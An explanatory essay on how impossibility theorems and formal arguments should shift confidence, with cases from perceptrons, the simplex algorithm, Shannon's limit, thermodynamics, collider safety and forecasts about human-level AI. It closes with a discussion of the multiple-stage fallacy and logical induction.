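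Mermin and Schack reply that the fourth assumption already defines the sum through the operators, so the rule about averages is an additional claim that can be false. This is a good answer to the suggestion that Hermann and Bell were confused. But the dispute is mainly about what von Neumann meant. Both sides accept that Bohm's theory is possible, so neither reading supports the lesson that Jauch and Piron drew.

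Bell's better-known theorem, from 1964, has held up much better. It limits how strongly the results of measurements on two distant particles can be correlated if neither measurement influences the other, and experiments have repeatedly found correlations above that limit. But *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective* (Cuffaro, 2015) warns that such results aren't no-go theorems until someone adds a claim about what they are supposed to exclude. They constrain explanations of quantum experiments, but they don't rule out building a classical machine that reproduces the same statistics, because the builder could, for example, run a wire between the machine's two halves.

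### Perceptrons

The perceptron is an early kind of neural network introduced by Frank Rosenblatt in the late 1950s. Its simple detectors each respond to part of an image. The machine multiplies their responses by adjustable weights, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in their 1969 book *Perceptrons* that such machines have serious limits.

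The smallest example is parity with two points, where the machine should answer "yes" if exactly one is black. Suppose each detector depends on only one point, the weights are *a* and *b*, and the threshold is *c*. With no black points the total is zero, so *c* can't be negative. Either black point alone must produce a "yes", so *a* and *b* both exceed *c*. Then *a* + *b* also exceeds *c*, and the machine wrongly answers "yes" when both points are black.

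Minsky and Papert proved the general case with an argument about symmetry:

1. Suppose that an image has *n* points and each detector depends on at most *k* of them.
2. Parity treats all points alike. If some set of weights works, the average of those weights over every rearrangement of the points works too.
3. After this averaging, the total depends only on how many points are black, and it is a polynomial of degree at most *k* in that number.
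4. The total has to cross the threshold every time the number of black points goes up by one, which makes *n* crossings.
5. A polynomial of degree *k* can cross a fixed value at most *k* times, so *k* is at least *n*, and some detector must depend on the whole image.

They also showed that, for any fixed limit on the size of the detectors, some images are too large for the detectors to determine whether a figure is in one connected piece.

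The book's proofs cover machines with one layer of adjustable weights, but many people later took the book to have shown that neural networks in general were a dead end. A second layer easily solves the two-point problem. One unit detects whether at least one point is black, another detects whether both are, and the output is "yes" when the first is on and the second is off. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgment" that the extension to many layers would be "sterile", and they called for research to confirm or reject it.

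The judgment turned out to be wrong. In 1969 nobody had a good way to train several layers, but in 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method for doing so, and used it on parity among other problems. Language models descend from those networks. The theorems about single-layer machines still hold, just as the theorems about parity and transformers still hold for transformers that answer without a chain of thought.

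The sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved and, in a 1996 account of the controversy, disputed the "official history" that the proofs alone ended research on neural networks. Rosenblatt and others already knew that a single layer was limited, and some research continued through the 1970s. Meanwhile, support was moving to symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit rules and symbols, and researchers in that field could use a theorem that seemed to rule out the alternative. So the wider claim spread partly because it suited a decision people were making for other reasons.

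### The simplex algorithm

Businesses use linear programming to find the best plan when resources are limited, such as the cheapest mix of crude oils for a refinery. The possible plans form a solid with flat faces, usually in many dimensions, and one of the best plans is always at a corner. George Dantzig's 1947 simplex algorithm starts at a corner and repeatedly moves along an edge to a better corner.

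In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty published a family of problems in which this takes extremely long. A version with three variables asks for the largest possible value of 100*x* + 10*y* + *z*, where no variable is negative and

*x* ≤ 1

20*x* + *y* ≤ 100

200*x* + 20*y* + *z* ≤ 10,000

Dantzig's rule changes whichever variable improves the total fastest per unit, so it starts with *x*. It takes seven steps and visits the other seven corners before it reaches the best one, where *z* is 10,000 and the other variables are zero. Increasing *z* first would have reached that corner in one step. On the version with *n* variables, the rule takes 2ⁿ − 1 steps, which is over a million billion when *n* is 50.

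By the time this theorem was proved, companies had used the algorithm successfully for two decades, and the number of steps was usually only a few times the number of constraints. Someone who knew only the theorem might have advised a refinery not to use the algorithm on large problems. It would also have been a mistake to infer from a favorable theorem that a method would be fast in practice. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that another method solves every linear program in polynomial time, and newspapers reported a major breakthrough, but in practice his method was usually much slower than Dantzig's.

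Both inferences assume that the problems people need to solve resemble the hardest ones. In 2001, Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng used a method called smoothed analysis to explain why they might not. An opponent chooses the worst problem they can find, and small random errors then change all of its numbers. Spielman and Teng proved that, on average over those errors, a version of the simplex algorithm takes a number of steps polynomial in the problem's size and in the inverse of the errors' size. Klee and Minty's long route depends on a precise arrangement of corners, which small errors are very likely to spoil.

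This theorem needs a bridge premise too. It covers one version of the algorithm, which commercial software doesn't normally use, and it assumes random errors in every number, which real data don't have. Many entries in a refinery's problem are exactly zero because a given oil has nothing to do with a given constraint. Smoothed analysis gives a plausible reason for the algorithm's speed, but decades of successful use are better evidence that the algorithm will work on the next problem.

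### Shannon's limit on communication

Some impossibility theorems have held up against everyone who had a reason to get around them. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that every noisy communication channel has a capacity. At any rate below the capacity, some code makes errors as rare as one likes. Above it, no code does. For a channel with bandwidth *B*, signal power *S* and random noise of power *N*, the capacity in bits per second is

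*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S* ÷ *N*)

A telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise can carry about 29,900 bits a second.

A rough geometric argument explains why. A message of *n* samples is a point in *n*-dimensional space, and noise spreads it into a ball of radius √(*nN*). All possible received signals lie in a larger ball of radius √(*n*(*S* + *N*)). The receiver can tell messages apart only if their small balls hardly overlap. Volume grows with the *n*th power of the radius, so the large ball has room for at most (1 + *S*/*N*)^(*n*/2) small ones, which allows ½ log₂(1 + *S*/*N*) bits per sample. The channel carries 2*B* independent samples a second, which gives Shannon's formula.

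The wider claim is that no engineer will ever send data reliably above the channel's capacity, and nobody has. The argument covers every possible code, including those not yet invented, because the channel has room for only so many distinguishable messages, however they are chosen. The remaining premises concern the channel. Engineers can measure its noise, limit its bandwidth with filters, and limit the power through the transmitter's design.

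An apparent exception to Shannon's limit shows that the limit depends on the channel. By the mid-1990s, telephone modems had reached 33,600 bits a second, close to the capacity engineers had calculated for a good line. A few years later, modems were receiving at up to 56,000. Converting the signal into digital form at the exchange had been adding noise, and internet providers avoided one of these conversions by connecting to the telephone network digitally. This gave the new modems a channel with a higher capacity, so they didn't break Shannon's limit.

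Shannon proved the positive half of his theorem, that good codes exist, by averaging over random codes, which are too slow to decode in practice. Engineers took 45 years to get close to the theoretical limit. In 1993 Claude Berrou and colleagues presented turbo codes, which needed about 17% more power than the theoretical minimum, and by 2001 other researchers had simulated codes that needed about 1% more. An optimist who relied on the theorem in 1948 would have been right that practical codes were possible, but could not have learned from it how long they would take to develop.

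### Perpetual motion

The second law of thermodynamics is that heat doesn't flow from a colder body to a hotter one unless something else changes as well. It follows that an engine working between a hot body at temperature *H* and a cold one at temperature *K*, both measured from absolute zero, can do work equal to at most a fraction 1 − *K*/*H* of the heat it absorbs. Between 600 and 300 kelvin, the limit is 50%.

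Suppose an inventor claims 60% efficiency. The engine takes 100 joules of heat from the hot body, does 60 joules of work and gives 40 joules of heat to the cold body. We use the work to drive an ideal 50% engine in reverse, as a heat pump. The pump takes 60 joules from the cold body and delivers 120 to the hot one. Overall, 20 joules have moved from cold to hot and nothing else has changed, which the second law forbids. The same reasoning applies to any design the inventor might draw, because we assumed nothing about what is inside the engine.

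People have been trying to build perpetual motion machines for centuries. The French Academy of Sciences stopped examining proposals in 1775, well before anyone formulated the second law of thermodynamics, and still no one has built a machine that works. Statistical mechanics also supports the law independently, by explaining that molecules can share energy evenly in vastly more ways than unevenly. This explanation predicts tiny, brief exceptions, which experimenters have observed in microscopic systems, but these exceptions can't be used to power a car.

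Kelvin used thermodynamics in this way in the same paper that underestimated the Earth's age. The geologist Charles Lyell had suggested that chemical reactions heat the Earth's interior and that electric currents caused by this heat then separate the chemicals again, in an endless cycle. *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* compares this to a clock that winds itself and runs forever. Kelvin was right to reject Lyell's cycle, and he could do so without knowing how heat moves inside the Earth, but he needed to know this to calculate the Earth's age, and he was wrong about it.

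Even the second law of thermodynamics can be misapplied. Some creationists argue that evolution is impossible because the law forbids an increase in order. But the law only rules out a fall in the total entropy, or disorder, of an isolated system. The Earth isn't isolated, because it receives sunlight and radiates heat into space. The argument also fails the proves-too-much test, because it would imply that a seed can't grow into a tree.

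### Models that change colour

The result of applying an economic model is often much harder to check than an engine or a modem, and Pfleiderer (2020), in *Chameleons*, describes how a doubtful model can then survive. He calls a model a chameleon if its assumptions have dubious connections to the real world but people still apply its conclusions to the economy without enough criticism. In his account, quoted by Foss (2014) in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, this starts when an economist writes a "bookshelf model", which uses terms that seem to refer to real things and assumptions that aren't absurd enough for readers to dismiss at once.

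Suppose an economist proves that banks should fund themselves almost entirely with borrowed money, in a model where a bank's loans never go bad. A lobbyist tells a committee that research has shown that high bank debt is efficient. When a regulator objects that loans do go bad, the lobbyist answers that every model simplifies, and that this one was only meant to explore a mechanism. The regulator drops the objection, and in the next speech the lobbyist again presents the model as advice. Either use would be acceptable if people kept to it. A model used to explore a mechanism doesn't need realistic assumptions, but then it can't justify advice to a regulator.

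Pfleiderer discusses several defences of such models. One is that we should judge a model by its predictions and ignore its assumptions. Milton Friedman's example was an expert billiard player, who plays *as if* he had solved the equations of motion. The example works because we can watch the player win. If we won't have a good test of a model's predictions for years, the plausibility of its assumptions is a large part of the evidence we have. Another defence is that all models deserve equal standing until someone tests them decisively. But we already know a lot about banks, including that some of their loans go bad, and can reject a model that depends on ignoring this.

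Someone makes the same switch if they use the Ingenia theorem to predict the next few decades but defend it as a purely asymptotic result. A reader can guard against this by asking, before anyone challenges the claim, which observation would count against it.

### Why famous cases give no failure rate

Dardashti describes another theorem with a sound proof but an unsound wider lesson. In the 1960s, physicists hoped to combine external symmetries, such as the laws of physics staying the same when an experiment moves to another place, with internal ones, such as the strong nuclear force staying nearly the same when protons and neutrons swap roles. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved from five stated assumptions that the two kinds can exist side by side but can't mix in any deeper way, and most physicists gave up trying to combine them.

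Within seven years, three groups working on other problems had found a way to mix them, now called supersymmetry. None of their first papers mentioned the theorem. Coleman and Mandula had assumed, without listing it, that a structure called a Lie algebra describes the symmetries, and the new theories used a more general structure that mathematicians had introduced in the 1950s. Experiments have not found supersymmetry in nature, but the theorem had seemed to show that no consistent theory could include it. So checking every listed assumption may not be enough, because the one that fails may be built into the notation.

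Dardashti concludes that physicists have often drawn lessons from no-go theorems that the theorems don't support. He says they can respond to such a theorem by giving up the goal, rejecting an assumption about the physical world, moving to a different theoretical framework, or changing the mathematical structure. A no-go theorem is useful because it shows that at least one of these has to change, and people who still want to reach the goal can then look for the change that gives up the least. Bohm kept the goal of a deterministic theory and gave up the idea that measurements reveal existing values, while the designers of 56,000-bit-per-second modems changed the communication channel.

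Counting Coleman and Mandula's theorem, five of the seven formal results in these cases supported a broader claim that failed. This isn't a reliable estimate of how often such claims fail, because choosing the cases differently could give almost any rate. Writers retell Kelvin's story because a great physicist was badly wrong, but nobody writes about the engineers who dropped a design after a short calculation showed that it would need more energy than it could get. Requiring a known outcome also excludes open disputes.

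Hindsight also makes the decisive premise look more obvious than it was. Kelvin had experimental evidence for a solid Earth, and most people who read Perry's objection in 1895 ignored it. Even after everyone knew Kelvin was wrong, people usually blamed the wrong premise for most of a century.

A historian could estimate a failure rate by collecting every impossibility theorem in a few physics journals from, say, the 1960s, and recording what the authors and the first people to cite them claimed each theorem ruled out. Someone who didn't know the outcomes could rate how well each claim's premises were supported, and then another person could check which claims had survived. This would also test whether measurable terms and enforceable assumptions predict success, or only seem to in a handful of famous cases.

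## Decide how much a formal result should change your confidence

Famous cases can't supply a failure rate, so readers have to estimate for themselves how likely an argument is to be sound. An argument is sound, in the sense used here, if its mathematics is correct and all its bridge premises are true. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to combine that estimate with a forecast. Let *X* be some event and *A* the claim that an argument about *X* is sound. Then

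P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

where P(*X* | *A*) is the probability of *X* if *A* is true. The formula follows from the axioms of probability, so people can dispute only the numbers they put into it.

Suppose a safety report calculates that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. That figure is P(*X* | *A*), the probability of catastrophe given that the report's argument is sound, because the calculation can't allow for unnoticed mistakes. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious mistake, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe in that case, the total is just over one in a million. Nearly all of the risk then comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (Alexander, 2010) makes a similar distinction between the confidence a model yields and the lower confidence we should have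 after allowing for flaws in it.

The correction matters most for extreme claims. If the report's risk estimate had been 10%, the same doubts would hardly have changed it. Impossibility arguments are the most extreme case, because their conclusion is that P(*X* | *A*) is zero.

### Particle colliders

Around 2000, some people feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven might create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the Earth into the same kind of matter. An influential analysis put the probability below two in a billion per year of operation. It relied on the fact that stars have survived similar collisions, which cosmic rays cause throughout the universe. The argument had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues point out that even a one-in-10,000 chance of an error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere, over a million times the stated risk.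 A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the 0.3% is not the chance of disaster.

In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the general argument from cosmic rays for its safety. If cosmic-ray collisions could destroy planets, nobody would be left on the destroyed ones to notice, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this and still got a risk below one in a trillion per year.

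In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord and colleagues use retractions as a starting point for estimating how often published arguments are wrong. In a large database of biomedical papers, journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000. A statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious errors is probably higher. Even hospital staff, who have strong reason to be careful, get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of cases. The paper itself mistakenly attributes the error in Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age to his ignorance of radioactivity.

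Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument could be flawed. They calculate that even someone who is 90% sure the argument is wrong should raise the one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in ten million.

The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva raised similar fears about black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. No single argument is reliable enough to justify that number, but the published safety analysis, which Mangano co-wrote, relied on more than one. It argued that black holes should evaporate, that any that didn't probably couldn't lose their electric charge, and that black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed stars that astronomers still see.

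Ord and colleagues still wanted more work done before the collider started. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, and society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They saw no good argument for a figure that low, but they conceded that we have very little idea what the figure should be, so a higher one is just as hard to defend.

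### A worked forecast

A forecaster reads a claimed proof that human-level AI is impossible. If the argument fails, she thinks there is a 60% chance of human-level AI by some date. If it is sound, the chance is zero. She gives a probability of 0.95 to the mathematics being correct. Given that, she gives 0.2 to the formal definitions matching what the conclusion is about. Given both, she gives 0.3 to real systems meeting the assumptions. The argument is then sound with probability 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.057, and her forecast is

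0 × 0.057 + 0.6 × 0.943 = 0.566

or about 57%. The table shows what happens if she changes her mind about each part.

| Mathematics correct | Definitions match | Assumptions hold | Argument sound | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 6% | 57% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 6% | 56% |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 26% | 45% |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 77% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 41% | 36% |

If a Lean check removed all doubt about the mathematics, her original forecast would fall by only about 0.2 percentage points. Better evidence for the two bridge premises would lower it by more than 40 points. As the last row shows, a proof with a 50% chance of being correct and strong bridge premises would affect her forecast far more than a perfect proof with weak ones.

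If she later finds a fatal error in the argument, she should go back to 60%, not to 100%. Refuting an impossibility argument removes a reason for doubt, but it doesn't show that anyone is about to build the thing.

The same formula applies to a model that predicts early arrival. If she thinks the model has a 40% chance of being sound, and human-level AI by 2030 is 90% likely if the model is sound and 30% likely if it isn't, her forecast should be 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 54%.

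### When the impossible thing happens

If the conclusion of a valid argument is false, at least one of its premises must be false. Evidence against the conclusion is therefore also evidence against the premises taken together.

Suppose the forecaster holds the more favourable view of the proof, with a probability of 0.95 for the mathematics and 0.9 each for the definitions and the assumptions, and human-level AI then arrives before the date. The argument was therefore unsound. Before the AI arrived, she gave a probability of 0.05 to an error in the mathematics, 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 to correct mathematics with the wrong definitions, and 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0855 to a false assumption with everything else right. If AI was equally likely to arrive before the date in all three cases, she can divide each probability by their total, 0.2305, to get new probabilities of 22%, 41% and 37%.

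Her confidence in the mathematics therefore falls only from 95% to 78%. If she had started at 99.99% because Lean had checked the proof, she would still be more than 99.9% sure of the mathematics, and the error would almost certainly be in the bridge premises. A working system can thus refute a bridge premise without refuting the theorem, as the ImageNet network does in Guerzhoy's version of the Ingenia argument.

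Weaker evidence should also change her confidence. Suppose a new system does something that is four times as likely if the argument fails as if it is sound. The odds that the argument is sound then fall from about 3.3 to 1 (77%) to about 0.8 to 1 (45%). Even if the 60% stays the same, her forecast rises from 14% to 33%.

If a defender retreats to a purely asymptotic reading, as with the Ingenia theorem, the argument could be sound and human-level AI could still arrive by the date, so P(*X* | *A*) is no longer zero. It might be close to 60%, in which case the argument has almost no effect on the forecast.

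### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying probabilities can make almost any argument look weak. If a critic lists ten premises and gives each a reasonable-sounding 90%, multiplying them leaves the argument with only a 35% chance of being sound. A critic could do the same to the argument that no perpetual motion machine will ever work, which deserves far more confidence than 35%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His dialogue *Hero Licensing* describes research in which experienced car mechanics estimated the probabilities of different reasons a car wouldn't start. They gave electrical faults a much higher total probability when asked separately about the battery, the alternator and the spark plugs than when asked about electrical faults as a whole. People tend to give a middling probability to any category they're asked about, so whoever chooses the categories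 can influence the answer. Yudkowsky thinks we should stop estimating the chance of success by dividing it into parts like this, rather than try to fix the method.

The AI researcher Nate Soares applied this criticism to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which multiplies the probabilities of several premises to estimate the chance of a catastrophe by 2070. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares notes that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ for an argument with *n* steps, which is 12.5% for three steps and under 2% for six. Carlsmith's estimate was about 5%. Soares's was 77% with three steps and 69% with six, so the number of steps affected his estimate even though he was trying to guard against this. But the gap between his estimates and Carlsmith's was much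 larger, and most of it came from real disagreement about AI.

Multiplying the probabilities of individual premises can give the wrong answer, partly because premises can be correlated. Suppose half of all authors understand AI systems well and get each bridge premise right 90% of the time, while the other half get each one right 10% of the time. If we don't know which kind of author wrote a paper, each premise has a 50% chance of being true. For six premises, multiplying these probabilities gives 1.6%. The correct answer is about 27%, because a well-informed author has a 53% chance of getting all six right. Each premise that turns out to be true makes it more likely that the author is well-informed, so the probabilities for later premises should be much higher than 50%.

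The forecaster avoids this error in principle, because each probability is conditional on the ones before it. In practice, it is hard to imagine that several doubtful premises are true and then revise the remaining estimates accordingly. Carlsmith suggests making the common cause a separate premise. The forecaster could first ask how well the author understands current AI systems, then, for each possible answer, estimate how likely the definitions and assumptions are to be right.

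Another complaint is that the conclusion may not need every premise. Yudkowsky writes that he has never seen an informal breakdown of this kind in which every premise was needed. This is a serious problem for someone who multiplies the probabilities of several steps and reports the product as the probability of the outcome. Carlsmith accepts that his estimates are lower bounds for this reason, though he doubts that other routes to catastrophe add much. The forecaster avoids this problem because an argument is sound only if all its premises are true, and the formula uses P(*X* | not *A*) to cover cases where the conclusion is true for some other reason.

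One of Yudkowsky's examples of the fallacy was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that frozen bodies will one day be revived. Kaufman defends the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He had used conditional probabilities, and saw no other plausible route to revival. He adds that businesses often estimate how many people will complete a process by multiplying the rates for each step, and that this works much better than guessing the total. That is good evidence for multiplying, but businesses can measure the rate for each step, while nobody has counted how often the definitions in an impossibility proof match what the conclusion requires.

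Multiplying the probabilities is fine if the premises are necessary, the probabilities are conditional, and a well-tested premise can get 0.999 instead of a cautious 0.9. Soares also recommends breaking down the opposite conclusion in the same way. Someone who lists everything an impossibility argument needs should also list what human-level AI by the date would need, such as enough computing power, enough money and no long pause in development. If both conclusions come out with tiny probabilities but can't both be false, at least some of the numbers are too low.

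Yudkowsky also rejects *Probing the Improbable*, arguing that a probability can be far from 50% without being too extreme. If 500,000 stories compete to be the most reviewed on a website, a story picked at random has a 1-in-500,000 chance. Ord and colleagues agree that tiny probabilities can be right, and note that nobody could run a lottery otherwise. But a lottery calculation is more reliable than an impossibility argument about AI, because millions of draws have tested our understanding of lotteries, while the AI argument may be the first of its kind.

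### A flawed argument may have a sound neighbour

An argument that contains a mistake may still be fixable. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the cosmic-ray argument as soon as they found the flaw. Anyone who predicted a disaster because of the flaw would have been wrong.

The forecaster should include this possibility in her 60%. For example, she might think that if the published argument fails, there is a 20% chance that a repaired version is sound, which would make human-level AI by the date impossible. If she gives human-level AI by the date a 75% chance otherwise, she gets 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%. If she had forgotten about repairs, she would have used 75%, which would be too high.

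Several weak arguments can also add up. Suppose ten impossibility arguments each have an independent 5.7% chance of being sound. The chance that all ten fail is 0.943¹⁰, or about 56%. If she gives human-level AI a 60% chance if they all fail, her forecast falls to 33%. But if all ten depend on the same definition of "human-like", and she gives that definition a 20% chance of being right, there is at least an 80% chance that they all fail. Her forecast then can't fall below 48%, however many arguments use that definition. The three arguments about black holes are more useful than three versions of one argument because they depend on different parts of physics.

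### Why a theorem can be news

Under standard probability theory, proving a theorem should not change a forecast. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first, and in ordinary logic a true mathematical statement follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. So anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 should already be certain of every theorem, including those nobody has proved yet. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. If it is a 7, a perfect reasoner is sure of this without calculating anything.

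People have limited time to think, so they can be uncertain about logical and mathematical facts as well as about the world. Thinking harder can tell you a digit of π, but not how a hidden coin landed. Readers can learn from a proof, even though it contains no new observations, because it saves them the thinking needed to reach the result.

Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a standard for good reasoning before a proof is available. They imagine a stock market in which a share in each mathematical statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the reasoner's probability that the statement is true. Each day a slow process proves more theorems, and the reasoner adjusts the prices. The prices meet the logical induction criterion if, roughly, no trader who uses a polynomial-time strategy and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits.

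Suppose the market charges 50 cents for "the *n*th digit of π is a 7", for every large *n*. If no efficient method predicts these digits and about a tenth of them are 7s, a trader can sell a share on each digit and make an average profit of about 40 cents per share. The criterion rules this out, so the price must settle near 10 cents long before anyone calculates the digits. This resembles the money-pump argument, but it requires protection only against traders who can compute their strategies efficiently.

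Garrabrant and colleagues also constructed an algorithm that meets the criterion. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still presents logical induction as one answer to the problem of logical uncertainty. But the algorithm is far too inefficient to use, and its guarantees hold only in the limit or after an unknown and possibly enormous amount of time, so the forecaster can't use it to decide what probability to give a bridge premise today. Its existence does show that a reasoner can be unsure about provable statements, learn from proofs and still meet a precise standard of rationality.

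The forecaster can make a rough update of this kind by hand. Suppose that before reading the proof, she thinks there is an 81% chance that both bridge premises are true and a 60% chance of human-level AI by the date, and she treats the two as independent. The proof, which she has no reason to doubt, shows that the premises can't both be true if human-level AI arrives by the date. She rules out that combination and scales up the probabilities of the remaining ones so that they add up to 100%.

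| Combination | Before the proof | After the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Premises true, AI arrives | 48.6% | 0% |
| Premises true, AI doesn't arrive | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| Premises false, AI arrives | 11.4% | 22.2% |
| Premises false, AI doesn't arrive | 7.6% | 14.8% |

Her forecast drops from 60% to 22%, and her confidence in the premises drops from 81% to 63%. If she had kept the premises at 81%, her forecast would have dropped to 11%. That would be right only if she had already taken her reasons for expecting human-level AI into account when she settled on 81%. People usually judge a premise such as "this definition captures human-like behaviour" before they see what follows from it, so they should reassess it afterwards.
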